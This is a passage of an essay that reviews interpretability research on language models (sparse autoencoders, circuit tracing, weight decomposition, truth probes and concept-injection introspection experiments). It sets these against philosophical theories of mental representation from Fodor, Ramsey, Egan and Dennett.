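The single feature has the lower penalty. The same holds for any vector, because a straight line is the shortest route to a point, so the penalty is lowest when a feature points directly at the vector. The only reason an autoencoder doesn't give every vector its own feature is that its dictionary is limited, so each direction has to serve many vectors. Suppose a layer's vectors include every mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in positive amounts. With two features, the autoencoder can reconstruct them all exactly at the lowest penalty by choosing those two directions. With a third, it can lower its loss by pointing the extra feature at a common mixture, such as (2, 1).

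Researchers see this in practice as *feature splitting*, in which larger dictionaries contain more specific features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature for saying "during" should have been active for all twelve, but each candidate was active for only some, and features became less general as the dictionary grew.

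A related problem is *absorption*. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active for "lion". But if the first points along (1, 0) and the model adds (0, 1) for what is specific to lions, the vector for "lion" is (1, 1). A single feature along (1, 1) represents this vector with a total strength of 1.41, whereas two separate features need 2. The autoencoder therefore does better if the "starts with L" feature switches off for "lion". If later layers use the first unit to determine whether a word starts with L, then the model has the token in this case, but the autoencoder misses it.

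Sparse decomposition looks for the description with the fewest active features, but which features the network uses depends on its later layers. If one later unit responds to the first entry of (2, 1) and another responds to the second, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the directions that matter. But suppose the only later unit has weights of 2 and 1 and fires above 4.5. The vector (2, 1) gives it 5, so it fires, while (2, 0) gives it only 4 and (0, 1) only 1. In that network, there is a good case for counting the combination as one token. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax mappings from a network to an algorithm allow too many claims about representation, and a dictionary that nobody has checked against later layers is such a mapping.

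### Changing Texas to California

Researchers can do this check by *steering*, which means changing the strength of a feature in the original network to see what happens. The most detailed studies used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This method replaces the autoencoder with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which computes features from the model's activations at one layer. Instead of reconstructing those activations, it uses the features to predict what the feedforward modules at that layer and later ones will add. Ameisen and colleagues then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its strength by a fixed weight. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, which they test by changing the features in the model itself.

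Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker but the features for saying a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model completed the text with "Sacramento".

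This is close to what Fodor asked for. The input text mentions neither Texas nor California, so the experimenters changed an intermediate step rather than a record of the input. The new answer was also correct given the content they had assigned to that step. But their "Texas" was a group of features they had assembled by hand, so the result is better evidence that the group is a token than that any single feature is.

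The experiment on intermediate steps is also partly circular. Lindsey and colleagues hold the features in earlier layers at values they choose, so direct effects within those layers have to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which don't have to agree with it.

Other experiments tested whether the features work in new contexts. When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature is active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model has to add 38 or 39 minutes to a starting time. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can calculate the publication year by adding the volume number to a year that ends in 9. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is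 hard to explain unless the model uses one type of state in sums that look nothing alike.

The model also seems to choose some rhymes in advance. Before it wrote the second line of a couplet, features were active for words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line in 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model wrote a line ending with the inserted word. In the example they studied most closely, the change had an effect only when made at the line break, where the features had been active. This is further evidence that the features help choose the rhyme in ordinary runs.

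Some interventions provide weaker evidence because they set features far above their normal strength. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, in English, French or Chinese, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, and the answer began to change at about four times. Activations that strong may never occur naturally, so the experiment shows that these features can make the model produce a synonym, but is weaker evidence that they normally do.

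The examples are also selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models, including models from Google and Alibaba. Some good examples, such as the features for addition, are enough to support the weak claim.

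### Different starting points

If autoencoders find the network's own tokens, two of them trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both its encoder and its decoder weights. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features for the small model Pythia 160M, but only 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries were larger.

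Features found in only one dictionary can still look meaningful. One such feature was active for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. So a clear label is poor evidence that a feature belongs to the network. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

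Gerasimov and colleagues report more favorable results on the same problem. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again varying only the starting weights, and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. The average was 75%. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because the model and dictionary were smaller and overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

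The researchers then removed features from the reconstruction and gave GPT-2 what was left. Removing unstable features made little difference to its predictions, even when they removed four times as many to compensate for those features being active less often. Removing stable features made the predictions much worse. The disagreement between dictionaries is therefore concentrated in features that affect the model's predictions less. Explanations of unstable features also mentioned substrings more than three times as often as explanations of stable features.

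The unstable features reflect more than noise, since together they occupy much the same part of activation space in every dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The autoencoders nearly always recovered the other 80. Features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well. In such a case, the network may have a repeatable state that spans the plane, while the individual directions come from the autoencoder.

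Stability alone doesn't show that a feature is one of the network's tokens. All 96 autoencoders had the same loss and data, so they could share a bias. If "lion" is common enough, for example, they might all absorb "starts with L" into a "lion" feature. But instability is a good reason to doubt that a particular direction is a token.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with random weights and between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. To score a feature, they had a language model explain when it was active, then tested whether the explanation helped a language model recognize the words that activated the feature in other texts. Features from random networks often scored about as well as those from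 trained ones, especially in the larger models.

One possible reason is that text already has the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to find, because any given word is absent from most sentences. A random network preserves much of this structure. The autoencoder may then find real patterns in the activations even though the network has learned nothing that uses them, just as a probe can find a sentence's words in an untrained network.

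One difference was that, in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words than those in earlier layers, as we would expect if the model were building more abstract representations. In random models they did not, and most features seemed to respond to only one word or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of stability also distinguished trained from random networks. The share of stable features collapsed when they used a GPT-2 with random weights, though explanations of the features could still score well.

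Korznikov and colleagues instead left the language model alone and restricted the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, each direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. These restricted versions came close to ordinary autoencoders on several standard scores:

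| Score | Restricted autoencoders | Ordinary autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the biggest problem for the evidence from steering, because features that training had barely shaped were just as good for editing the model. But the restricted versions were less random than they sound, because each left either the encoder or the decoder free to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any given direction perpendicular to the starting one. The vectors in the main experiments had 2,304 entries, and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A restricted feature could therefore learn to point largely toward something real.

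Edits might also succeed with a poor dictionary. With any dictionary that reconstructs both activation vectors well, swapping *all* the features that differ between two sentences has nearly the same result as swapping the vectors themselves. An edit is evidence about particular features only if it changes just a few of them. The addition experiments meet this condition better than an edit that changes hundreds of features at once.

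Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment used artificial data, so they knew the true features. They made vectors of 100 entries by adding together about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation in the vectors. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. Real networks may be easier or harder to decompose, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features.

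### When one direction is not enough

Some concepts don't fit a single direction. In the earlier example of word statistics, the seasons formed a square, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). If the days of the year filled in the loop between them, a dictionary with four features could give one to each season, and a date between winter and spring would activate both the winter and spring features. A dictionary with twelve could give one to each month. If feature strengths can't be negative, any dictionary needs at least three directions to reach every point on the loop, but the loop doesn't determine which three.

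Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements of this kind for days, temperatures, colours and ages in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved a state gradually from the average position for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. They also found that autoencoders usually cover such a curve with many overlapping features, each active over part of it. Autoencoders with different starting weights could cover the same curve differently, which would explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries.

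This also helps explain why steering with one feature can fail. If we add the summer feature to the state for winter, we get (0, 0), which is the middle of the loop and doesn't correspond to any season. Adding the spring feature instead gives (1, 1), which lies outside the loop. To get from winter to spring, we have to turn the winter feature down while turning the spring feature up.

On the representational theory, the natural vehicle in such a case is the position on the loop, and the features are one set of coordinates for that position. A position that varies continuously is more like the hand of a dial than like a word, but Fodor allowed any property that brings tokens under causal laws to play the role of a symbol's shape. Such a position can also misrepresent.

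### What the features leave out

Paulo and Belrose report that many researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. That plan depends on the strong claim, and circuit tracing gives some idea of how far current features fall short of it.

When Ameisen and colleagues ran a small 18-layer model with its feedforward modules replaced by 10 million features, its top prediction for the next word matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it included only words that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they added an *error node* wherever the features failed to reproduce the model's activations. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace where they come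 from.

Two scores measure how much these error nodes matter. The first gives partial credit and is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from something other than errors. The second is stricter and rewards complete paths from the text to the answer. For one example prompt, the first score was 0.80 and the second 0.61. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were errors, so the graph could not show how the model had recognized the request.

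Some of what is missing may be rare features, which Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders missed and a larger dictionary might include. A larger dictionary would not help with attention, though, because circuit tracing copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly shows that the model picked the option marked as correct, but not how the model identified that option.

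Sparse features can also give a false picture of the steps in a model's computation. When asked to complete an analogy about Copenhagen, a model seemed to have features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this to a single early step, because one of its features can contribute to every later layer. If the model really went through the longer sequence, the simpler graph is wrong about how one representation causes the next, which is what the representational theory describes.

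Ameisen and colleagues tested this more generally by making the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. So the features are a reasonable guide to how a change affects the next layer, but a poor guide to its effects many layers later.

Much of what a network does could depend on built-in rules, like the one that brought out the queen in Dennett's chess program, and Fodor's representational theory does not require a system to represent those rules. The theory would face a problem only if the thoughts that cause behaviour also had no identifiable state. The error nodes leave that possibility open, because they are part of the model's activity and affect its answers.

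### Decomposing the weights

Newer methods decompose a network's weights instead of its activity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defined a network's mechanisms as the components of its weights that give the shortest total description of what it does on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the aim but changed the training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

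In the Clouseau network, for example, the four weights were the sum of a grid for the belief about the hotel and a grid for the belief about the train. We could also split the weights by input, with one grid for the first column and one for the second. The question about the hotel, (1, 1), would then get (3, 3) from one grid and (−1, 1) from the other, and the network would need both to reach the right answer, (2, 4). With the original split, it needs only the hotel grid, so we can delete all or part of the train grid without changing the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues look for splits like the original one, in which the components add up to the real weights and each input needs as few of them as possible. During training, another procedure searches for the most damaging way to delete the unneeded components, and the answer must stay the same even after that deletion.

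These requirements should prevent feature splitting. Suppose a decomposition had two full copies of the hotel grid, one for questions in English and one for questions in French. Together they would add up to twice the grid that the network contains. An autoencoder has no such limit on what its dictionary adds up to. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than with transcoders. They also used the components to edit by hand how the model predicts words for emotions.

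A component of the weights is not a token, because it is permanent, and on Fodor's account it belongs with the built-in rules. But each component in these methods is the product of two vectors, one for what it reads from the activations and one for what it writes. The reading vector shows which aspect of a temporary state the network responds to, which an autoencoder does not show. If one component reads (1, 0) and another reads (0, 1), we have a reason to divide (2, 1) along those directions that doesn't depend on which description is shortest.

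However, examining the weights doesn't always settle which features are the network's own, because a weight matrix also generally has many possible decompositions, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They narrow the choice by learning features and weight components together, so that each component is in use only when its feature is active. This let them decompose individual matrices in much larger models, including Qwen-3-8B. For one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, they tested whether a language model could pick out the odd example among five, four of which activated the same component. It succeeded 62% of the time with their components, but only 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which had only been shown to work on the small model.

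At this larger scale, however, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that answers survive the deletion of unneeded components, because it gave mixed or worse results, and so they lost its protection against duplicates. Their components and features also match partly by design, since one sparse code determines when both are active. To check the match, they trained a separate autoencoder on the matrix's output and asked a language model whether each component had a similar meaning to the feature it affected most. This comparison is fairer, but it depends again on which directions the separate autoencoder learns.

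## When would such a state be a mental representation?

Many plants have an internal clock that prepares their leaves for dawn before any light arrives. The clock is in a definite state at each moment, that state affects what the plant does, and it can be wrong about the time, for example if the plant is moved to a room where the lights come on at midnight. The clock therefore arguably meets the requirements of tokening, causal efficacy and content, yet hardly anyone thinks that plants have minds. A state in a neural network might also meet all three requirements without being mental.

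### Pumps and sponges

Some philosophers doubt that most network states are even representations. In *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey (2007) argues that anyone who posits an inner representation has to explain how it functions as one, which he calls the job description challenge. Suppose a biologist calls a structure a pump, but it only absorbs a chemical. The structure is really a sponge, and calling it a pump explains nothing. Similarly, Ramsey says, a state that only passes an effect along is a "mere causal relay", even if theorists call it a representation.

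Ramsey uses a compass to show that a theory of content does not meet this challenge. The needle means north because its position depends on where magnetic north is. Someone could understand this without knowing how a compass works as a representation, which is by informing a person about directions. A brain or a network contains no such person, and adding a small inner reader would only raise the question of how that reader's mind works.

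Ramsey is especially suspicious of states that people call representations only because something reliably causes them. Akagi's examples in *Representation Re-construed* include cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies and the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. We can explain why the flytrap closes by describing its trigger and trap, without saying that the trigger means "insect here". Ramsey thinks that connectionist theories mostly posit states of this kind. The chimpanzee detector in the four-unit network fits his description, since all it does is switch on when a certain pattern reaches it.

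Ramsey thinks maps and models are different because a system can use them without an inner reader. If a system works out what to do by operating on an internal structure that matches part of the world, the structure stands in for that part. He thinks classical computational theories posit representations of this kind.

Some trained networks, like Othello-GPT, seem to have such representations too. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) notes that much connectionist research assumes that a trained network takes on the structure of its task. A flytrap's trigger has the same effect every time, but the effect of Othello-GPT's state for one square depends on the rest of the board, as we would expect of something that stands in for a square.

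Morgan replies to Ramsey that relays and maps are not two kinds of thing. For example, a fuel gauge is a relay because fuel reliably causes the needle's position. But it is also like a very simple map, because the range of needle positions mirrors the range of fuel levels, with higher positions corresponding to more fuel. If Morgan is right, Ramsey can't accept maps and reject relays. But Morgan adds that map-like states occur in plants, so they are not distinctively mental. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts that the idea of a map-like representation, on any interpretation, can do what philosophers want from it.

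Morgan suggests that when people call inner maps mental, they are thinking of the models we use in memory and imagination, when the thing represented is absent and so cannot cause anything. Othello-GPT does less well by this standard, because Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it uses its representation of the board to play out future moves. The rhyme features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer to meeting the standard, because they represent a word the model has not yet written.

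*Representation Re-construed* proposes a condition on the whole system, namely that reliable detectors count as representations only in systems we regard as organisms. This may describe how biologists talk, but for a language model it replaces a question about the model's states with one about how people see the model.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that inner tokens exist and have effects, but denies that their content helps explain what a system does. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* starts with a device that adds. When it is in the states we pair with 2 and 3, it goes into the state we pair with 5. One mapping sorts the device's physical states into symbols, and another assigns numbers to the symbols.

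Egan's "theory proper" of a visual system includes the mathematical function it computes, the steps and states involved, and facts about what normally causes those states. She thinks this is enough to explain why an animal succeeds. She calls the claim that a state represents an edge or a fly an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the machinery to the ability researchers set out to explain.

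The choice of gloss therefore depends on what someone wants to know. To explain a frog's place in its environment, a researcher may say that its visual state means *fly*. To explain how the visual mechanism works, *small dark moving thing* may be better. Egan does not think we need to find out which gloss is really right. Her view would also end the dispute over what a language model's "Paris" state is about. Someone studying how the model handles geography could say it is about the city, and someone studying its next-word predictions could say it is about text.

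Egan holds in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that states are accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss. This is a large concession for a representational theory. Fodor wanted one state to have both meaning and causal power, but for Egan only the causal power belongs to the state itself.

A reader of Egan's summary objected that researchers can't leave interpretation until last, because they start with abilities such as catching prey, which they already describe in terms of what the animal is doing. Egan answered that the explanation need not use the same terms as the description of what it explains. That seems right, but Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* raises a harder problem, because one mechanism can compute two functions. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only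 when both its inputs are high. If high voltage means 1, the gate computes "and". If low voltage means 1, the same gate computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is. Shagrir argues that each reading can explain a different ability. If the theory proper leaves out all interpretation, the mathematical function also becomes part of the gloss.

It is also unclear where glosses come from. A researcher who interprets a frog's brain has thoughts about frogs. If those thoughts have content only relative to someone's gloss, it is hard to see how anyone came up with the first gloss.

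### Beliefs without tokens

Daniel Dennett's view does not require tokens. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behavior we can reliably predict by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and acts sensibly in light of them. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that the patterns it picks out are real because they allow predictions that would otherwise be far harder to make. The chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" shows such a pattern, though it contains no token with that content.

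Ramsey points out that we can take the intentional stance toward anything. We could, for example, attribute to a rock the belief that it should stay still. Dennett can reply that attributing this belief doesn't help us predict what the rock will do, whereas someone playing against a chess program would predict its moves much less well without attributing beliefs to it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a similar view of language models without examining the models' internal workings. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever start from the fact that people constantly and sincerely say that these models answer questions. They argue that answering a question makes sense only if one has beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that a model answers questions also justifies us in saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

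The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a huge table of every sensible conversation. It would behave as if it had beliefs, but it is very hard to accept that it is thinking, which is a problem for purely behavioral views. Millière and Buckner stress that language models are not such machines, because their capacity to memorize is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data. But Block's example suggests that what happens inside a system matters too. Representationalists can say that the machine lacks states that stand for things and combine to produce new answers. They can also say that Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train rather than his belief about the hotel, a difference that may never show in his behavior.

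Dennett's view has an advantage when no single internal state corresponds to a belief. A language model, for example, may store one fact in several places and use different copies for different questions. If its answers form a stable pattern, Dennett can credit it with one belief, whereas a representationalist first has to find something the copies have in common.

### From "Paris" to a thought

For a representationalist, a feature for "Paris" is at most a concept. It can't be true or false, because it doesn't attribute anything to Paris. Even a state that meant "Paris is in Italy" would not be a belief unless the system treated it as true. A model that reads "Tom thinks Paris is in Italy" may need a state with that content to answer questions about Tom, but it should not use that state to plan a trip. Fodor used the terms "belief box" and "hope box" for such differences in use.

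In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three grades of understanding that partly follow this progression. A model has *conceptual* understanding if one feature connects different appearances of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if it links features into particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes. It has *principled* understanding if it finds a compact rule behind many facts that it would otherwise have to memorize. Their evidence for the third grade includes "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, quite suddenly begins to get new examples right.

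Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and is most active only when the bridge is present. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature has a causal role. But the answer doesn't show that the model had acquired a false belief about itself, because the same change made it bring every conversation back to the bridge, which looks more like an urge to mention something than a belief.

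Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models have the organization needed for all three grades, but that the same models also contain shortcuts and memorized fragments. The second grade is closest to thought, because a link between Jordan and basketball can be true or false. But readers need the same kind of link to follow a novel about a basketball player, and they don't believe what the novel says. The grades describe how well a model connects its information, so we could know that a model has all three without knowing which contents it believes.

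Chalmers has proposed a research program to answer that question, which he calls propositional interpretability. Its main challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time. Millière and Buckner explain that Chalmers means "generalized" attitudes, which need not share every property of human belief and desire. Researchers could therefore make progress without first agreeing whether the AI system has a mind.

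A list of active features could be the same whether the model represents Paris as north of Lyon or Lyon as north of Paris, so it would not be a thought log. Feng and Steinhardt's binding tags could supply some of the missing structure. A thought log would also have to record whether the model believes the proposition, wants it to be true or is merely considering it.

### Looking for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, sets four standards for a state that represents what a model believes. It should be *accurate*, in that it mostly tracks the truth. It should be *coherent*, so that if it assigns rain a probability of 0.9, it assigns no rain a probability of 0.1. It should be *uniform*, so that one method of reading it works for geography, arithmetic and every other subject. And the model should *use* it to produce its output.

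None of these standards is enough alone. For example, a state that tracked what most people believe could be perfectly coherent and fairly accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a model to be approximately coherent, and they rely on the other standards to narrow the choice. They say coherence and uniformity come in degrees, and they expect real models to be somewhere in the middle on uniformity. They acknowledge that the standards suit only theories on which belief involves an inner representation, so Dennett could ignore them.

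The most promising candidates are directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found these directions for simple statements, such as those about which country a city is in. Probes trained on one subject often worked on others. Moving a model's activations along these directions could make it treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false, which is some evidence that the model uses them.

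Levinstein and Herrmann found that popular truth probes did worse than guessing on the negations of the statements they were trained on. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann suggested such a probe may have learned something like "is a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

A two-unit layer shows how a probe can do worse than chance. Unit 1 has the value 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Unit 2 has the value 2 if the two places named in the sentence belong together and −2 if they don't. A probe trained on the first two sentences in the table can learn a rule that adds unit 1 to twice unit 2 and classifies the sentence as true if the total is positive.

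| Sentence | Activity | Probe's total | Unit 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |

The probe misclassifies both negated sentences, although the layer contains a unit that classifies all four correctly. *Truth is Universal* (2024), by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, reports something similar in real models. One direction separated true from false sentences whether or not they contained a negation, while another direction reversed its labels for negated sentences. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences could find the first direction, so the earlier failures were partly due to the probes.

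This explanation is incomplete. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Patrick Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements became harder to separate as their wording became less like the models' training text. If a state marks "Paris is in France" as true but fails to do so when the same claim is phrased unusually, it is responding partly to the sentence and not only to the proposition, which counts against uniformity.

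In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues studied why models learn such directions. They trained a very small network on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network learned to separate the two because this helped it predict what came next. The direction therefore has a clear use, but it may not be the use that belief requires. A reader who expects more errors because a text has been unreliable is judging the text. To serve as a belief box, the direction would also have to determine which statements the model relies on when it draws its own conclusions.

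Measuring how strongly a model believes something is harder still. Millière and Buckner report Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street's objections to three common methods. A model's stated confidence depends on the randomness with which it generates text. How often it repeats an answer depends on settings that the user controls. The probability it gives to a word is not its confidence in a claim, since it can express the same claim in many different words.

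### Asking the model

Another approach is to ask the model what it is thinking. An accurate answer might show that a state has a role in the model beyond the one a probe detects. The representational theory does not require that a thinker be able to answer, however, and people are often unaware of the processes behind their own judgments.

It is hard to check a model's answer about what it is thinking, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the "thought" himself. He recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for that concept. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it noticed one. The model succeeded only if it said that it noticed a thought *before* mentioning the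 concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because an injected vector makes a model more likely to say the word anyway, so the model could correctly complete the sentence "I am thinking about" without having noticed anything.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tried a version of it on six models that accept images. The table gives results for the best layers. The studies scored answers differently, so the comparison is rough.

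| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | not separated | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | 45% | 35% | 3 of 972 |

The lack of false alarms is impressive, and Lindsey found that injections did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald's controls were less reassuring, because at many layers Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, 29% of the time it said that it felt as though it had hands. But at the better settings it reported its own injections more often than it made any of the false claims.

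Qwen named the wrong concept in 4,733 cases, and 75% of those answers were "apple". If the model had partial access to an injected thought about betrayal, for example, we would expect its wrong answers to be related to betrayal. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is, and that they name the right concept only because the injection makes them likely to output that word.

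Gemma may be an exception. It named the exact concept in 31% of cases when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it about injected thoughts, but in only 3% when they made the same injection and asked for the first word that came to mind. If the injection merely made the word more likely, it should have done so for both questions. But none of the other models they could compare this way showed the same advantage, and Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to 3% when the image contained an object.

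Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect injections as such. They added a condition in which they used a prompt to push the model toward a concept, without directly altering its activations. Four open models often called this an injection, even though they had been told how the two differ. So the models may detect only that their state is unusual. Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect detection would not show that a model represents its own states, because a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length.

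Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a test of whether models can report on their beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had measured how strongly a fact stored in a model competes with a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They sorted the cases into three groups by this measure and asked the model to predict the group. Gemma predicted correctly 48% of the time on one version of the test. Singh and colleagues got 57% with a linear probe given only the model's initial vectors for names like "France" and "Rome", so the model could have succeeded without consulting its beliefs.

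Training can greatly raise detection rates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which light fine-tuning raised detection to 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2% for new concepts, with no false alarms. But Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism specific to this task rather than reveal a general ability.

The experiments are more informative about attitudes than about introspection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma a blank grey image and asked it to report separately what it saw and what thought it had. Gemma never reported the injected concept as something it saw at the weakest injection strength, but it did so in 23% of cases at twice that strength and in 51% at four times, although the content was the same throughout. The difference between seeing and thinking therefore seems to depend partly on signal strength, which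 is a much cruder arrangement than a separate box for each attitude.

Lindsey also found a state that plays something like part of the role of an intention. The experimenters wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that the word was an accident. But when they had also injected the "bread" vector into its activations before the reply, it answered that the word was intended. The model was apparently using its earlier state to judge whether the word was its own. But an intention should also produce the action, and here the experimenters supplied the word.

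### Acting on a belief

Beliefs and desires are supposed to work together to produce action. Someone who wants to win a chess game and believes that moving the rook will win it tends to move the rook. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have robust representations of the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, because nearly every theory ties those to dispositions to act. The answer matters morally on some views. They note that frustrating something's desires is one way to harm it, though being harmed may also require consciousness.

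Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. Models' behavior in games seems to involve rich plans, which they find suggestive but not decisive. On Patrick Butlin's account, as Millière and Buckner summarize it, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for what they help it achieve over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Designers usually specify the goals of today's systems, so Butlin thinks most of them lack desires in this sense.

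The main evidence against stable beliefs is that a model's answers can change when someone rewords the question. The model could have no settled view, or it could have one while the wording affects only its answers, just as people say different things to different audiences without changing their minds. The model's internal states should differ between these two cases. If its internal estimate of whether a statement is true stays the same while its answers vary, the model may have a belief that it does not always express. But an estimate that has no effect on the model's later inferences or actions is not working as a belief, even if it is accurate.
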